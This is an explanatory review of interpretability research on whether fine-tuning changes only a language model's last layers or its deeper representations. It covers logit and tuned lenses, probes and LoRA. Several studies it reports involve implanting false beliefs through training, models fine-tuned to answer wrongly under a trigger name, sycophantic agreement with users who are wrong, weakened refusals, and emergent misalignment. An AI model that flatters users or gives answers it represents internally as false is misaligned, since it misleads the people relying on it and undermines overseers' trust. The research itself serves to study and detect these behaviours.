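# Late-layer output overrides after fine-tuning: shallow modification or deeper change?

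## What a late-layer override is, and what "shallow" and "deep" can mean

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It processes the text through a stack of layers, often several dozen, and its answer comes from the vector that the last layer outputs. In a late-layer override, the middle layers favour one answer and the last layers produce another. Researchers usually discuss this pattern in connection with fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model. A common reading is that such a change is shallow, meaning that the old answer is still there and the new training has only covered it up. That may be right in some cases, but "shallow" can refer to several different claims, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

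*Layer of Truth* (Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka, 2025) gives a simple example. The researchers took models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters (the numbers, or weights, that training sets) and trained them further on generated texts that asserted false facts, such as forum posts and news items in which hockey players hit a ball instead of a puck. For the question of which animal runs the fastest, the true answer was "cheetah" and the implanted one was "tiger". The researchers compared copies of a model saved at steps 100 and 11,610 of this training, checking which answer was ahead at every layer. In both copies, "cheetah" was ahead from the start. In the later copy, its lead shrank through the middle layers. From about layer 26, the lead recovered in the earlier copy but collapsed in the later one, which answered "tiger".

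On the question about a horse-like animal with black and white stripes, by contrast, the later copy switched from "zebra" to "okapi" around layer 9, and the remaining layers only strengthened the switch. So one round of training may produce an override for one fact and a mid-depth change for another. But these are only two curves for two questions, and Churina and colleagues did not intervene on any layer to find out what causes the collapse.

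### From prompt to answer

The model splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token's position, it keeps a running vector called the residual stream. This vector starts as the token's embedding, a learned list of numbers that depends only on that token. Each layer computes an output from the vector and adds it back. Each layer includes an attention mechanism, which lets a position use information from earlier positions but not later ones, so information from the text must move forward to the last position before it can affect the next token.

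Write $h_0$ for the embedding at the last position and $u_\ell$ for what layer $\ell$ adds there. After $L$ layers the stream holds

$$h_L = h_0 + u_1 + u_2 + \dots + u_L.$$

A final matrix, the unembedding, turns this vector into scores. It has one row $w_t$ for every token $t$ in the vocabulary, and the score of that token, its logit, is $w_t \cdot N(h_L)$, where $N$ is a normalisation that rescales the vector. For two competing answers $a$ and $b$ the useful quantity is the logit margin:

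$$m = (w_a - w_b) \cdot N(h_L).$$

A positive margin means that the model gives $a$ a higher probability than $b$. Once the scale of the final vector is known, the margin can be written as a sum of one contribution from the embedding and one from each layer. Suppose the embedding and the first 25 layers contribute a total of +6, and the remaining layers contribute −9. The final margin is −3, so the model gives $b$ the higher probability, even though the running total was +6 after layer 25.

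The cheetah curve plots such running totals. Churina and colleagues put each partial sum $h_\ell$ through the unembedding in place of the finished one, a method called the logit lens, and compared the first token of each answer. The cheetah is already far ahead at the embedding, before any layer has run, but this lead is probably an artefact of the lens. At that point the vector at the last position depends only on the last token of the prompt, so it cannot contain anything about fast animals. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, a 2023 paper on correcting such readings, found that the logit lens systematically gives some vocabulary items more probability than the model's final layer does. Comparing the two copies is safer than relying on either curve alone, since much of this bias should be common to both.

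The term $u_\ell$ also depends on the earlier layers, because layer $\ell$ computes it from everything they have added. If training alters layer 5, layer 30 may add something different even though its own weights are unchanged. A jump in the margin at layer 30 shows where the effect appears, but the cause may be in a much earlier layer.

A model's middle and last layers can disagree without any fine-tuning. *Overthinking the Truth*, published in 2023, reported that when a prompt contained worked examples with wrong answers, the final layers of models that had not been fine-tuned made their answers worse. Deng (2026), in *Wrong Before Right*, describes the opposite pattern across 17 models. On sentence pairs that differ in a negation or a similar operator, the middle layers lean towards the wrong answer and the last layers correct it. We can therefore learn about fine-tuning from an override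 only by comparing the fine-tuned model with its base model, which is the same model before that round of training.

### What training changes

In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect prompts with the responses they want and adjust the weights to make each token of those responses more probable. Churina and colleagues used a similar method, continued pre-training, which applies the same next-token objective to running text. In both cases the objective depends only on the output probabilities and does not reward or penalise a model for leaving its middle layers unchanged, so where the change ends up has to be measured. Deng trained models from two families to invert a preference, and reports that Qwen2.5 learned the inversion as a late-layer patch and Llama-3 as a mid-layer rewrite. This shows that the training target alone does not determine which layers change, though two families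 are thin evidence for a general rule.

Many of the experiments use LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that freezes each original weight matrix $W$ and trains only an addition to it. In the notation of *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes*, a 2026 paper on what such additions reveal about their training data, the new matrix is

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA,$$

where $B$ has only $r$ columns and $A$ only $r$ rows, and $\alpha$ is a constant that sets the scale. With $r = 8$, say, and a matrix thousands of entries wide, the addition has very few free numbers. LoRA typically trains less than 1% as many parameters as the model has. It is tempting to call such a change shallow for that reason alone, but low rank restricts what each addition can do and not which layers receive one. Researchers commonly add LoRA matrices all the way up the stack.

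### Five claims behind one word

Someone who calls a fine-tuning change shallow may mean any of the following:

1. Location: the change sits in the last layers.
2. Readout: the model represents the matter as before, and only the computation that turns the representation into an answer has changed.
3. Self-containment: the late change works without any altered computation in earlier layers.
4. Reversibility: a little further training undoes the change.
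5. Carry-over: the change does not spread to related questions.

"Deep" is then the denial of whichever claim is at issue.

A claim about where an override is located can only sensibly concern the part of the change that decides the answer, because some difference in the early layers is nearly guaranteed. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) includes a control in which two LoRA models were trained on random subsets of data, with no difference in honesty between them. A probe, a small classifier trained on internal activations, could tell the two models apart almost perfectly from layer 1 onwards in all five architectures.

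An early example for readout comes from *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023), which fine-tuned 96 models to answer questions wrongly when the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt and correctly when "Alice" did. Probes on the middle layers usually still tracked the truth in Bob's prompts. This is a favourable case, however, because the training also required correct answers for Alice, which gave an incentive to keep the truth available. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports something similar without that incentive. After fine-tuning on harmless data had weakened a model's refusals, the internal signal for refusing still rose through the middle and late layers, but the signal for complying rose earlier and higher. The paper places the decisive change in the final layers, but the earlier rise of the complying signal suggests that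 the change begins before them.

A change in how a model uses its representation of a text can start in the early layers and still leave that representation largely alone. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) gives the clearest example. It tested whether six base models and their post-trained versions could tell if German texts were written by a human or an AI. Probes separated the two classes well, but the models' own answers did not, and on average post-training made the models less sensitive to the difference. In the two models with saved checkpoints from each training stage, the weights responsible for the change were in the early layers, even though a failure to use available information suggests a late-layer problem. From mid-depth onwards, the internal states that carried the change were those at positions after the text, where the question stands, not those of the text itself.

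Some other training does seem to change the representation. In synthetic document fine-tuning, researchers implant a claim by training a model on generated documents that treat it as true. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) measured how strongly layers 16 to 28 pointed towards words for falsity just after a false statement. The original model scored 0.534. A model trained on the false claim being tested scored 0.006, though it still scored 0.324 on false claims that other models had learned. The model therefore appears to no longer represent the claim it was trained on as false, but the paper cautions that training may instead have changed the format of the representation so that the lens no longer detects it.

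A late-layer change is self-contained to the extent that its effect doesn't depend on what the earlier layers pass to it. In *Same Targets, Different Computation*, Zhou (2026) splits a model at a chosen layer boundary into an upstream state, the residual vectors that enter the boundary, and a late stack, the layers from there to the end. He then runs the late stack of a fine-tuned model on the upstream state of its base model. For OpenMath2, a mathematics-trained descendant of Llama-3.1-8B, replacing the base late stack with the fine-tuned one moved the margin towards the fine-tuned model's token by 3.43 logits on the base state and by 3.28 on OpenMath2's own, so the effect hardly depended on the upstream state. In five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, the same replacement moved the margin by 0.76 logits on the base state and by 2.44 on the tuned model's own. Someone who examined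 only the finished models would find a large late effect in both cases and might describe both as late patches. For the instruction-tuned models, that description would leave out most of the mechanism, because most of the late effect depends on the tuned upstream state.

In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) studied small models on tasks simple enough to define exactly. They found that an ability which fine-tuning had apparently removed could return within a few steps of further training, and they described the fine-tuning as a "wrapper" around the old ability. The speed of reversal does not by itself show where in the model the change was made. It can mislead, as in the refusal example, where harmless training weakened the behaviour but the internal refusal signal behind it survived.

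Carry-over concerns behaviour on questions that were not in the training data. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 300 in-character exchanges for each of 15 historical personas. The models took on the identities in 98.4% of tests. However, they reasoned from the persona's false beliefs, such as a light-carrying aether for Darwin, in only 34.5% of downstream questions, and those beliefs rose by just 0.05 on a truth probe where the average falsehood scores 0 and the average truth scores 1. With a more thorough procedure that trains a model on a written description of a character, downstream reasoning followed the false beliefs 70.1% of the time, while the probe score rose by a still modest 0.124. The researchers also tested emergent misalignment, in which narrow harmful training produces broadly harmful behaviour.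 Those models reasoned from false claims 82% of the time and the probe score rose by 0.28, although the claims were different. Training on character descriptions came fairly close to emergent misalignment in behaviour, with less than half the shift on the probe.

Some definitions deliberately combine several of these claims. In a post on its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic defines the depth of an implanted belief by whether the model uses it in related tasks, whether it survives argument and extended reasoning, and whether internal activations represent it as they represent genuine knowledge. That is a sensible standard for a belief, but the character-trained models show that a change can do well on some of these criteria and much worse on others.

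### Depth in layers and depth in the response

"Shallow" is also used for a change that affects only the first few tokens of a response. For example, a model might learn to open with an apology and a refusal but, if someone forced it past that opening, continue much as the base model would. Because each new token takes a fresh pass through all the layers, such a change could involve any layer, and a change in the last layers can affect every token the model writes.

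Most layer-by-layer measurements look at a single position, often the first one where two answers or two models differ. Zhou tested how much this choice matters. At randomly chosen later disagreements between base and tuned models, the late stack's dependence on its own upstream state was 56% as large as at the first disagreement, and it was still clearly present eight tokens into a fixed continuation. He also tested whether a single token affects the text that follows. On school-level mathematics problems, forcing an instruction-tuned Llama to write its own token rather than the base model's at the first substantive disagreement slightly raised the accuracy of the remaining text, from 71.7% to 74.9%.

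Written reasoning adds another kind of depth. Within one pass, the number of layers limits the length of a computation. When a model writes out intermediate steps, each written token goes back in as input, and every layer can process it again. If a late-layer override changes an answer, the replacement answer becomes part of the input for all later tokens once it is written. But later positions can also use attention to read the middle-layer vectors at earlier positions, where the old answer may persist. The architecture alone doesn't determine which answer will have more influence on the next step.

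### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The dispute draws on a broader claim about post-training, the stages that turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. In 2023 Chunting Zhou and colleagues proposed that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learned almost entirely during pre-training", while later training teaches it which formats to use with users. They called this the superficial alignment hypothesis, and supported it by showing that about 1,000 examples could teach a pre-trained model to follow instructions well. Others have since pointed out that LoRA gets good results while training few parameters, or that a well-designed prompt can produce much of the same behaviour without any training.

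Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, object that the hypothesis long lacked a precise definition. "Knowledge", "capabilities" and "formats" could each mean several things, so supporters offered seemingly unrelated arguments for it. Critics took it to predict that performance would level off after very little training, and showed that on many tasks it does not. A supporter could reply that an ability may be present and still take a lot of training to bring out, and the hypothesis's original wording is too imprecise to settle which side is right.

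The hypothesis also does not mention layers. Laubrock takes it to predict that post-training leaves representations largely intact and changes how the model reads them out. His results on how the model represents the texts mostly fit that prediction, even though the responsible weights were in early layers. Vergara-Browne and colleagues propose measuring superficiality by the length of the shortest program that adapts a pre-trained model to a task, and a short program may change the first layer as easily as the last.

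## Reading the model's answer at each layer

The simplest way to look for an override is to use the logit lens to end the model's computation early at each layer and check which answer scores highest. Reports of late-layer overrides often start from the resulting trajectory. However, much of this evidence comes from experiments that changed only the prompt. These experiments help us learn how to read a trajectory, but they don't show what fine-tuning does.

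### The two lenses

Write $W$ for the unembedding matrix and $u_k$, as before, for what layer $k$ adds to the residual stream. Starting from the vector $h_\ell$ at layer $\ell$, the model's final scores are

$$W\,N\big(h_\ell + u_{\ell+1} + \dots + u_L\big).$$

The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, drops everything that the later layers would add:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = W\,N(h_\ell).$$

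The margin between answers $a$ and $b$ at layer $\ell$ is then $m_\ell = (w_a - w_b)\cdot N(h_\ell)$. $N$ divides by the overall size of the vector, which differs from layer to layer, so a margin of +4 at layer 10 doesn't represent the same support in the residual stream as a margin of +4 at layer 30. If the normalisation only rescales the vector, it doesn't change the sign of the margin.

Later layers usually add something on average, whatever the prompt, so dropping them can distort the reading. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* fits a separate correction for each layer:

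$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = W\,N(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell).$$

The vector $b_\ell$ makes up for the average contribution of the later layers. The matrix $A_\ell$ converts the residual vector from the format of layer $\ell$ to the one the unembedding takes as input. To fit both, the researchers ran ordinary text through a frozen model and minimised the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the lens's prediction and the model's final one. KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ.

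The logit lens gives the output the model would produce if its remaining layers did nothing, whereas the tuned lens estimates the model's final output based on what usually follows similar hidden states. The tuned lens's reading of a middle layer can therefore include some of what the later layers usually do, which is a problem when that is what we want to study.

### One trajectory, from start to finish

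*Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, a study of sign errors in mathematics, gives a good example of a trajectory. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) tracks how far the plus or minus sign that a model is about to write is ahead at each depth. In one of its five models, on cases where the sign was correct, the median lead was:

- +14.3 at 21% of the way through the layers
- −2.4 at the halfway point
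- +4.4 at three quarters
- +8.8 at the end.

The paper attributes the early peak to copying. After that, the sign falls behind and regains the lead only in the later layers. Nobody had trained this model to change its signs, and the sign it wrote was correct, yet the second half of the curve on its own looks like a late-layer override, with one sign ahead in the middle and another at the end. On correct cases in Qwen, another of the five models, the written sign was behind until 94% of the way through. A model's final answer can therefore take the lead very late in an ordinary, successful run.

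### False examples in the prompt

An early result in *Overthinking the Truth* made overrides a subject of study. The researchers gave 11 models up to 40 worked examples of a classification task, such as sorting sentences by sentiment, followed by a new item. One version of the prompt had correct labels, while the other had them swapped consistently, so that every example of a given class carried the same wrong label. Three of the models were instruction-tuned, but the researchers always compared two prompts given to the same model.

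Accuracy with correct labels and accuracy with false labels rose together through the early layers, then split at what the researchers call the critical layers. In GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, the split came between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. After it, accuracy kept rising with correct labels and fell with false ones. Removing everything after layer 16 raised GPT-J's average accuracy under false labels from 37.4% to 47.7%, but lowered it by 1.5 percentage points under correct labels. The gain was much smaller in some other models, and in GPT-NeoX it was under one percentage point, less than the standard error.

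The researchers then looked for which parts of the late layers were responsible. A layer has several attention heads, each with its own pattern of attending to earlier positions, and a feed-forward network (MLP), which processes each position separately. In GPT-J, removing only the late attention heads worked nearly as well as removing the late layers entirely (47.6%), while removing only the late MLPs had almost no effect (38.0%).

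To find individual heads, the study used a toy task with labels such as "sport" for a vegetable. It picked the five heads that attended most strongly to the labels of earlier items in the same class as the new item. On average, these heads raised the false label's logit by 6.5 more than the correct label's, compared with about zero for random sets of five heads. Removing the five, which make up 1% of GPT-J's heads, closed an average of 38.9% of the accuracy gap between false-label and correct-label prompts across 14 datasets not used to choose them. It hardly affected accuracy with correct labels.

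This is good causal evidence that late heads copying false labels produce part of the override, though more than 60% of the gap remains. The heads add support for a rival label, but the experiment doesn't show that they erase the correct one. Stopping at the critical layer also improved accuracy on most datasets in every model the study tested, even when the examples were correct, so late layers can make answers worse when there is no false label to copy.

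The weights were identical in both conditions. The curves split in the middle layers and accuracy fell in the late ones because the text at earlier positions differed, and the late heads used that text. Changes to early layers could affect the late heads in a similar way, so a late turn in a fine-tuned model's curve doesn't show that training altered the late weights.

### Why a trajectory needs a baseline

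*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) also changed only the prompt, giving six base models eight worked examples that all carried one label, followed by an item with a different correct answer. For instance, a prompt might give eight examples labelled "cat" and then describe a dog. Accuracy was at most 12% in every model, compared with 51% to 86% when the labels were balanced.

Liu applied the logit lens to Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers. Accuracy was close to 100% at layers 9 to 11 with both uniform and balanced labels, then fell to 0% by layer 14 with uniform labels and to 49% with balanced labels. Only about half of the drop can therefore be attributed to the uniform labels. Without the balanced-label comparison, the results would suggest a perfect override, in which the model always computes the right answer and then discards it.

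The plateau at 100% also needs careful interpretation. Liu scored only the items whose correct answer was "dog", because a model that has just seen eight "cat" labels gets the "cat" items right trivially. But a lens that ranked "dog" above "cat" at those layers for any text would also score 100%. Liu responds to worries about lens bias by noting that both conditions use the same lens and the same target word. That addresses the worry for the difference between the two curves, but not for the claim that the middle layers have computed the correct answer. *Overthinking the Truth* removed any constant bias towards one word in its two-class tasks by counting the correct label as chosen only when its probability was above that label's own median over the dataset.

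The effect of the uniform labels also began before the last layers, and the two conditions already differed clearly at layer 3. When Liu copied attention outputs from the balanced run into the misled one, the five most effective layers were 14, 9, 15, 7 and 10, which together recovered 89% of the gap. Three of those five come before accuracy starts to drop.

Late layers may make a leading word less likely even in a model that has not been fine-tuned. Liu cites 2024 work by McDougall and colleagues on "copy suppression", which found attention heads that suppress copied tokens. If a model has such heads, some leading answers will become less likely near the final layers regardless of any fine-tuning.

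For a fine-tuned model, the natural baseline is the base model on the same prompt, read through the same lens:

$$\Delta_\ell = m_\ell^{\text{fine-tuned}} - m_\ell^{\text{base}}.$$

Suppose the fine-tuned model's margin for the old answer falls from +5 at layer 20 to −2 at the end, a drop of 7 logits. If the base model's margin falls from +5 to +1 over the same layers, 4 of those 7 logits were already lost before fine-tuning, which accounts for a shift of only −3. Fine-tuning still flipped the final answer, but with a smaller shift than the full 7-logit drop. Reading both models through the same lens is straightforward if training left the final normalisation and the unembedding unchanged. If it changed them, part of $\Delta_\ell$ may come from the lens itself.

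### Does a late divergence show a deep change?

Researchers have also used the same kind of curve to reach the opposite conclusion, that a change is deep. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with a user who is wrong. They gave seven models multiple-choice exam questions, again varying only the prompt. The questions were either plain or had an added sentence such as "I believe the right answer is B", and the suggested answer was always wrong. On average, the models agreed with the user 63.7% of the time.

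To see when this happened inside Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct, the researchers applied the logit lens and rescaled the logits $l_A$ to $l_D$ of the four answer letters at each layer:

$$\text{DS}(x) = \frac{l_x - l_{\min}}{l_{\max} - l_{\min}}.$$

For roughly the first ten layers, this score favoured neither the correct answer nor the user's. The scores for the two prompts diverged from around layer 16, and by about layer 19 the user's answer scored clearly higher if the prompt contained the opinion. The score does not reflect how far apart the logits are, so logits of 1.00, 1.01, 1.02 and 1.03 produce the same four scores as logits of 1, 2, 3 and 4.

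With the opinion in the prompt, the correct answer never got a strong lead. According to the paper, the opinion seems to prevent the preference for the correct answer from forming. So despite the paper's title, the last layers aren't overriding a correct answer that the middle layers had already settled on.

The claim of "deep representational shifts" rests mainly on a second measurement. At each layer, Wang and colleagues computed the KL divergence between the lens's output distributions for the plain prompt and for the prompt with an opinion. The divergence stayed negligible through the early and middle layers and rose sharply near the end, a few layers after the answer scores turned. They concluded that sycophancy starts as a shift in output preference and is then consolidated by a deeper change in how the model represents the question.

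This measurement can't support that conclusion, because both distributions have already gone through the unembedding. If a late layer added a vector pointing from the correct letter towards the user's letter and left the rest of the residual stream unchanged, the divergence would jump even though the model's representation of the question had stayed the same. A large change in what the model represents could also leave the divergence near zero for many layers, if it had little effect on which words the lens predicts. The low values in the early layers are therefore weak evidence that the model processed the two prompts alike.

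The delay between the two measurements may also arise because the answer scores cover only four letters, whereas the divergence covers the entire vocabulary. Suppose that two letters share 1% of the probability at a middle layer and that the opinion changes their split from 9:1 to 1:9. The KL divergence is then about 0.018. If the same two letters share all of the probability at a later layer, the same reversal gives 1.76, a hundred times as much. The divergence can therefore rise late because the answer letters take up most of the probability only in late layers, even if there is no second stage.

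The researchers also ran a causal test by swapping residual vectors between the two prompts at the layer where the divergence was greatest. Replacing the opinion run's vector with the plain run's cut Llama's sycophancy by 36%, and the reverse swap raised it to 47%. For Llama, however, they used layer 32, the last one, although the paper elsewhere puts the peak at around layer 23. Only the normalisation and the unembedding come after the last layer, so swapping the vector there is close to swapping the answer.

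"Deep" here partly means late in the stack. Other researchers would look at a change confined to the last layers and call it shallow.

### When the middle layers are wrong

If the middle layers hold the model's real view and the last layers cover it up, the middle-layer answer should usually be the better one. It was often worse on Deng's 278 pairs of short texts, which differ only in a negation or another wording that reverses the right answer. For two candidate answers, he computed the margin at each layer for both texts and subtracted one from the other:

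$$D_\ell = m_\ell(\text{text 1}) - m_\ell(\text{text 2}).$$

If the lens has a constant bias of, say, +4 towards one of the candidate words, both margins contain it, so the subtraction removes it and leaves the effect of the reversing word. Deng found that $D_\ell$ took the wrong sign somewhere between 25% and 90% of the way through the layers, before later layers corrected it. In most trajectories of a working model, one would instead expect $D_\ell$ to start near zero and move towards its final sign. The 17 models had between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters, and all got at least 97% of the pairs right at the output.

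Deng also checked that the dip wasn't an artefact of the lens. He moved a middle-layer vector into a neutral prompt and let the model continue from there. The vector pushed it towards the wrong word. On Qwen2.5-7B, he also switched off what the last 15% of the layers add. Accuracy fell only from 98% to 95%, but the errors were concentrated in the pairs with large dips. The model's answer flipped on 11% of the pairs in the third with the largest dips and on none in the third with the smallest. For pairs about who did what to whom, the figures were 29.3% and 3.4%.

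The wrong answer in the middle layers of these models is real in the sense that later layers can use it. But it's more plausible that the middle layers have not finished combining the reversing word with the rest of the sentence than that the wrong answer is the model's true belief and the correct output a cover-up. An old answer in the middle layers of a fine-tuned model could likewise be an intermediate result, and its presence there doesn't by itself make it more genuine than the output.

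*Listening to the Wise Few* (2024) supports this with a different method. It counts how many attention heads in each layer select each option of a multiple-choice question, based on the match between the internal vectors that determine where a head attends. In a 28-layer model, all 28 heads of the first layer selected option A regardless of the correct answer. A little before the middle layer, up to 25 of 28 heads selected "I don't know", whether or not the model's final answer was right. If we took the middle layers as the model's real opinion, we would conclude that it didn't know the answers to questions it went on to answer correctly. Some wrong answers did follow a correct choice in the middle layers, but the paper describes the overall pattern as "a failure to consolidate" more than as the overwriting of a correct answer.

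### Where the lenses fail

The logit lens was developed on GPT-2, where it works fairly well, but in other models it can be close to useless at many of the layers. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* found no sensible predictions before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B. In BLOOM and a small OPT model, the lens's top prediction at more than half of the layers was often just the last input word. We can still compute a margin between two answers at such layers, but it carries very little information.

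The logit lens can be strongly biased towards some words, even where its predictions look reasonable. The tuned lens researchers averaged the logit lens's predictions over a large amount of text and compared them with the model's average output. At most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two differed by 4 to 5 bits. By the same measure, the outputs of Pythia models with 160 million and 12 billion parameters differ by 0.0068 bits.

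They also conclude from this that a logit lens trajectory can't be read as a belief that the model updates as it goes. When a rational agent revises its beliefs on new evidence, nobody can predict the direction of the revision in advance, since the agent would already have taken it into account. With a biased lens the direction is often predictable, because the words it underrates at middle layers tend to gain probability by the end.

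The tuned lens greatly reduces this bias, and some causal evidence suggests that it picks up what the model uses. Researchers erased individual directions from the residual vector at one layer of a Pythia model and found that the directions that most affected the lens also tended to most affect the final output (a rank correlation of 0.89). They also used the tuned lens to reproduce the effect of false examples in BLOOM and GPT-Neo, models on which the logit lens failed.

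Models also differ from one another. DoLa, a technique that relies on lens trajectories, boosts words whose probability grows between an earlier layer and the last, on the theory that factual knowledge emerges gradually in the later layers. In its original tests, on Llama 1 models, it made answers more truthful. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested it on ten models. On the question set TruthfulQA, scored by whether the single correct option ranked first, two models improved (Llama 1 and Pythia), five stayed the same and three got worse.

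In the trajectories, the correct and incorrect answers both had very low probability until they rose sharply at the same layer. A positive margin before that layer could mean that one answer has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and the other 1 in 100,000, so it would be an exaggeration to say that the middle layers "hold" the more likely answer. A study that reports a middle-layer preference should also report how probable the leading answer was.

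A trajectory also contains information unrelated to the answer. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) asked models that take images as input whether a picture contained a certain object, and recorded the tuned lens's scores for "yes" and "no" at every layer. From these two curves alone, they could recover much about the picture that the question had not mentioned. A bump in a yes-or-no curve may therefore reflect some other feature of the input rather than a change in which answer the model favors.

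### Reading a fine-tuned model

A further difficulty with a tuned lens is deciding which model to fit it on. Its developers applied a lens fitted on LLaMA 13B to Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA, keeping the corrections $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ but using Vicuna's own unembedding. Compared with a lens fitted on Vicuna itself, the LLaMA lens was at most 0.3 bits per byte less accurate on general text and no worse on chat data. They concluded that fine-tuning had barely affected the representations that the lens uses.

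That result is encouraging, but it comes from one pair of models and is averaged over large amounts of text. An implanted false fact affects only a few words in a few contexts, so a borrowed lens could misread all of them without visibly changing the average.

Fitting a new lens on the fine-tuned model isn't obviously better. Deng fitted one tuned lens on text of the same kind as his test pairs and another on general text. The dip towards the wrong answer shrank with the first lens and came back with the second. His explanation is that the first lens had learned the late correction and applied it to the middle layers. Similarly, a lens fitted on text where the fine-tuned model gives its new answers may learn a late-layer override and show the new answer in the middle layers, even if only the last layers produce it. A lens fitted on the base model can't learn the override, but it may fail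 if fine-tuning has changed the format of the middle layers. It seems sensible to use both lenses and check whether they agree.

The studies of false examples, uniform labels and user opinions compared different prompts on the same model. Deng also compared models before and after fine-tuning, and found that training can change the middle layers while the output stays correct. Among Qwen2.5 models with at least 3 billion parameters, the instruction-tuned versions had larger dips than their base models, but in Llama-3-8B the dip became slightly smaller after tuning. These comparisons use the transplanted-vector test because the logit lens had overstated Llama's dip about thirtyfold (0.72 against 0.023).

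Deng also trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with LoRA on the correct answers alone. The model reached 100% accuracy on new pairs, but its dip grew from 0.129 to 0.360. When he trained the same base model on the same data with an added penalty for wrong margins in the middle layers, accuracy was again 100%, but the dip was only 0.043.

Deng's experiment with an inverted preference comes closest to the usual picture of a late-layer override. He reads the result as a late patch in Qwen2.5 and a mid-layer rewrite in Llama-3. For each model, he recorded the last depth at which the sign of $D_\ell$ still disagreed with the output. In Qwen2.5-7B, training moved this point from 52% to 64% of the way through the layers. In Llama-3-8B, it moved from 44% to 41%, a shift of about one layer out of 32, which is weak evidence of a rewrite. In both models, about half of the total weight change was in the later half of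 the layers. So even Qwen2.5 changed throughout its layers, and its trajectory alone doesn't show which changes produced the new answer.

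## What probes, similarity scores and weight changes show

A lens only detects information that already points towards particular output words. A model could represent whether a statement is true along a direction that the unembedding barely responds to, and a lens would miss it. Probes can find such information because researchers train them on labelled examples of it, which is why much of the evidence that a fine-tuned model retains an old answer comes from probes. Other studies measure how much a layer's residual vectors or weights changed, rather than what the layer represents.

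### How a probe works

To train a probe, researchers run a model on inputs with known labels and record the residual vector $x$ at one layer for each input. They then fit a classifier, usually logistic regression, that predicts the label from the vector:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot x + b).$$

Here $\sigma$ turns the score into a probability. Training the probe changes $w$ and $b$ but not the language model. A common measure of success is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

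A probe can score well for uninteresting reasons, so the way researchers test it matters. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on four base models to separate unsafe requests from safe ones. He used XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which both safe and unsafe requests contain alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?". He held out a whole type of prompt along with its dangerous counterpart, and chose which layer to probe using only the remaining types. A random split could have put similar "kill" prompts in both the training and the test data.

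He also trained a classifier on the text alone. It reached an AUC of 0.728, against 0.878 to 0.931 for the probes, so the probes picked up something beyond the wording. On prompts from a different benchmark, OR-Bench, their advantage was smaller in most of the models, at 0.03 to 0.20. The probes also flagged 29% to 42% of the OR-Bench prompts that sounded harmful but were harmless.

Even a well-tested probe shows only that the residual vector contains enough information to predict the label, which the rest of the model may not use. The vector has thousands of dimensions, and training the probe picks whichever direction separates the classes best, whether or not any later layer responds to it. Laubrock's probes, for instance, separated human from AI texts that the models could hardly tell apart when asked. To find out whether a model uses a direction, researchers have to change the residual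 vector along it and see whether the output changes.

A probe can also fail when the information is present. Tsatsos points out that a linear probe on one layer can miss information that the model encodes non-linearly or spreads over several layers.

### Telling two fine-tuned models apart

In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari used LoRA to train two versions of each of five models with 1.4 to 9 billion parameters, one only on correct answers to TruthfulQA questions and the other only on plausible but incorrect ones. She then averaged the residual vectors over each text and trained a probe at every layer to distinguish the "honest" version's vectors from the "dishonest" version's.

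In four of the five models, the AUC reached 1.000 by layer 3. It did so at layer 1 in Llama-3.1-8B, layer 2 in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-2B, and layer 3 in Gemma-2-9B. Pythia-1.4B reached 0.9997, but only at layer 23. These results don't establish that training on false answers changes how a model represents honesty from the first layers up, because two other differences between the classes could produce the same result.

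Probes can separate correct from incorrect answers partly by differences in the text. The same probing procedure on the models before fine-tuning gave an AUC of 0.72 to 0.84. Since there is only one base model in each case, this separation must come from the answers themselves. Answer length doesn't explain it, because a probe that used only length was at chance.

The other is the training run. The two LoRA models in Zolfaghari's control, whose training data did not differ in honesty, were about as easy to separate, with an AUC of about 0.99 to 1.00 from layer 1 onwards. She calls this a LoRA fingerprint. She suspected an error and found that identical vectors had ended up in both the training and test data, but the fingerprint was still there after she corrected this.

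Such a high AUC doesn't require a large change. At layer 1 of Llama, the signal separating the honest and dishonest versions had a length of 0.05, while the average residual vector there had a length of about 31. A probe can detect a tiny difference if it is consistent. Without added noise, the probe scored perfectly in both early and late layers. When Zolfaghari added strong random noise to the dishonest version's vectors, the AUC fell to 0.61 in Llama's early layers but stayed at 1.0 in the late layers, so the late signal was much more robust.

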